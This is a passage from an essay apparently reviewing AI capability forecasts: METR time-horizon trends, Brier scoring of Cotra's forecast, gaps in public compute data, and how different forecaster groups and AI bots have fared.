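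Faisal, citing The Information, reports that in METR's November update, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, the horizon doubled three times in the roughly ten months between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Over the same period, a seven-month doubling time would have produced a horizon of about 13 hours, the path to Cotra's median about 17, and a 3.6-month doubling time 34.

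The fourth step failed because Cotra saw that the slope might have changed but raised the median only slightly, from a little under 20 hours to 24. The interval was also rather narrow, but widening it around the same median would have helped less than raising the median further.

Some of the gap may come from the change in test suite, since 40 hours on METR's November suite may not equal 40 hours on the suite Cotra had in mind. But results on the old suite already showed a doubling time of 3.6 months, so the new tasks can't explain all of it.

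By March, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra guessed that the figure would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. Cotra didn't take the 12 hours literally, and pointed to agents that had completed certain precisely specified projects, such as writing a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months. With 10.5 months left, 12 hours would grow to 91 at a 3.6-month doubling time. After correcting for noise in the human times, METR estimated 7.6 hours, which would grow to only 57. If the reported horizon of a work week for GPT-6 Astra is about right and the trend holds, the year will end at roughly 70 to 85 hours. The March guess would then be too high, but much closer than the January median.

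### Scoring with the Brier score

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Cotra's three percentiles give probabilities for three yes-or-no statements. Suppose METR's final figure for 2026 is 60 hours, which makes all three statements true. The last two columns show how the wider forecast above would have scored.

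| Statement | Cotra's probability | Brier score | Wider forecast's probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The horizon is above 15 hours | 80% | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | 81% | 0.04 |
| The horizon is above 24 hours | 50% | (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 | 64% | 0.13 |
| The horizon is above 40 hours | 20% | (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 | 42% | 0.34 |
| Average | | 0.31 | | 0.17 |

If the final figure had been 20 hours, Cotra would have scored 0.11 and the wider forecast 0.21. The wider forecast's advantage also doesn't show skill, because the person who set its median knew how the year went. The three statements all concern a single number, so they provide much less evidence than three separate tests would.

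Statisticians call the Brier score a proper scoring rule because forecasters get their best (lowest) expected score by stating the probability they believe. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while saying 100% gives 0.30 and saying 50% gives 0.25. Scoring forecasters only on whether the event came true would favor whoever sounded most certain.

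Forecasters have to keep an old forecast on record when they replace it. In their November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts for a "Superhuman AI Researcher", the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. All of them now think it will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. If it does happen in 2027, the August forecast should still receive its own score, which will be worse than the November one. The record should also include the condition about a slowdown, because otherwise a deliberate slowdown would look like a forecasting error.

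Sarma and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which events should prompt a reassessment, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own. Doing so makes it harder to explain away a surprise afterward.

### How little public evidence there is

Predicting capabilities from planned chip purchases requires data on past systems whose training compute and capability are both public. In August 2026, Costa checked 62 selected systems, 27 closed and 35 open-weight. Of these, 43 had a compute estimate and 26 had a METR time horizon, but only seven had both.

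Companies have mostly stopped disclosing compute, and none of the closed 2026 systems in Costa's sample has a compute estimate. The open-weight systems all have compute estimates but no METR horizons. A line relating compute to time horizons would therefore rest on seven closed systems, all released before 2026. It couldn't show whether compute, better methods or larger inference budgets had caused the improvement.

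The evidence also comes from few sources. Of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 (73%) come from METR's time horizon program. Costa calculates that this concentration is equivalent to having only 1.85 equally large sources. A flaw in METR's tasks could therefore affect most of the results. Forecasts that seem independent can share this weakness. For instance, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast dates after METR estimated how much faster Anthropic was making progress.

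This is one author's selected sample, so the percentages don't describe all AI systems or evaluations. Costa chose many of the systems for a planned analysis of compute and capability. An audit built around Epoch's index would probably have found a different dominant source. AI companies also have far more data than they publish. Still, the overlap of only seven systems makes it hard to fit the relationship between compute and capability from public records.

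Costa's proposed remedy is mostly to report more with each dated forecast: the exact version of the test, how its results connect to older versions, the inference budget, and how far the sources depend on each other. Costa also wants forecasters to try their method on past data, including periods when the test changed, under rules that they can't change afterward.

### Which groups have forecast AI well

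Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Many of the forecasts came from LEAP, a Forecasting Research Institute panel that asks experts, the public and superforecasters the same questions. Superforecasters are people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events.

| Forecasters | Todd's verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Far too low, with the public among the worst | Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026; they had $100 billion by July |
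| AI experts | Too low, but better than superforecasters | Researchers surveyed in December 2024 put the solution of a famous open mathematics problem in about 2054 |
| Todd | Better than most, but mostly too low | Expected 23% on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026; AI reached 53% a year early |
| AI company leaders | Slightly too high | Things they expected within six months took six to 18 |
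| *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress | Among the most accurate | Events moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario |

Most LEAP forecasters expected an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and AI reached it in April. Todd had forecast six hours, which still looked about right in October. Forecasters were more accurate about the wider economy. Most expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now, and there haven't been any.

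Scoring the forecasts in October made underestimates easier to find than overestimates, because a forecast for the end of 2026 can already have proved too low but can't be shown to be too high until the year ends. Todd's median forecast for the revenue of the leading AI companies, $225 billion by the end of the year, may yet prove too high. The errors are also related. Progress was faster than the older trend throughout the period, and five forecasts that all missed this change are closer to one mistake than to five independent ones. If progress had been slower, superforecasters might well have beaten the company leaders.

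A different choice of forecasts gives the opposite impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 of the most prominent public predictions. By August, five had been settled, and only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The other four, including one that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, overestimated how fast AI would progress. People remember predictions like these because they were bold, so their failure rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

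A group's forecasting record also depends on which measure is used to score it, as *AI 2027* shows. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. But by Todd's count, overall progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario. Lifland and colleagues, some of whom wrote *AI 2027*, calculated in November that AI's speedup of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario.

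AI systems can now make forecasts themselves. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. A team of all 274 bots lost by about 12 points, so adding more forecasts doesn't help if most of them are poor.

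Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, but that nobody yet knows how well this carries over to other kinds, such as conditional questions. One conditional question is how a ban on chip exports would change AI's scores in 2028. Sarma and colleagues consider such questions especially useful to governments, since an ordinary forecast doesn't show what difference a decision would make. For now, AI forecasts are a cheap second opinion on an AI capability question, and forecasters should score them separately before relying on them.

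### Did forecasts tied to human level do worse?

Forecasts that don't refer to human performance are easier to settle, but they can still be wrong. No study appears to have compared them fairly with other forecasts, and the available records don't clearly favor either kind. Two of the Ledger's four misses, that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, compare AI with people. The one success also does, because human contestants set the standard for a gold medal. Another miss, that AI would write 90% of code, sets no human level. Among the forecasts that Todd scored, some of the largest errors were about FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, where the forecasters only had to predict a percentage.

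Forecasts of full human-level AI are hard to include in any comparison because almost none has reached its date. Sarma and colleagues say the field has too few resolved forecasts to check anyone's calibration, meaning whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Survey answers also depend heavily on wording. In the 2023 survey, the median date for full automation of labor was 2116, against 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. Even with the same definition, framing the question differently could move the answer by 10 to 15 years. This sensitivity to wording is a reason to distrust the dates, but it doesn't measure their accuracy.

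Simply comparing the scores of old forecasts would be misleading. Questions about human level tend to have later deadlines and vaguer criteria than other questions, and different people often answer them. If forecasts on human-level questions scored worse, any of these differences could be the reason.

A fair study could use tests for which researchers have already measured a human baseline. Suppose experts average 62% on a biology test. One randomly chosen group of forecasters would estimate the chance that AI will match the expert average by the end of 2027. A second group would estimate the chance that AI will score at least 62% by then, without learning where the number came from. A third would be told that the expert average is 62%. All three would see the same past AI scores. The questions would resolve identically, so a consistent difference in Brier scores could only come from the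 wording.

It would need about 125 questions to detect an average difference of 0.05 between the groups, if that difference varied from one question to another with a standard deviation of 0.2. The questions should cover several fields and deadlines, because one unexpectedly good model could otherwise settle most of them at once. The researchers should also count the human-level questions from existing platforms that nobody can settle. A forecaster who chooses such a question may never receive a score, and a comparison limited to settled questions would not show this.
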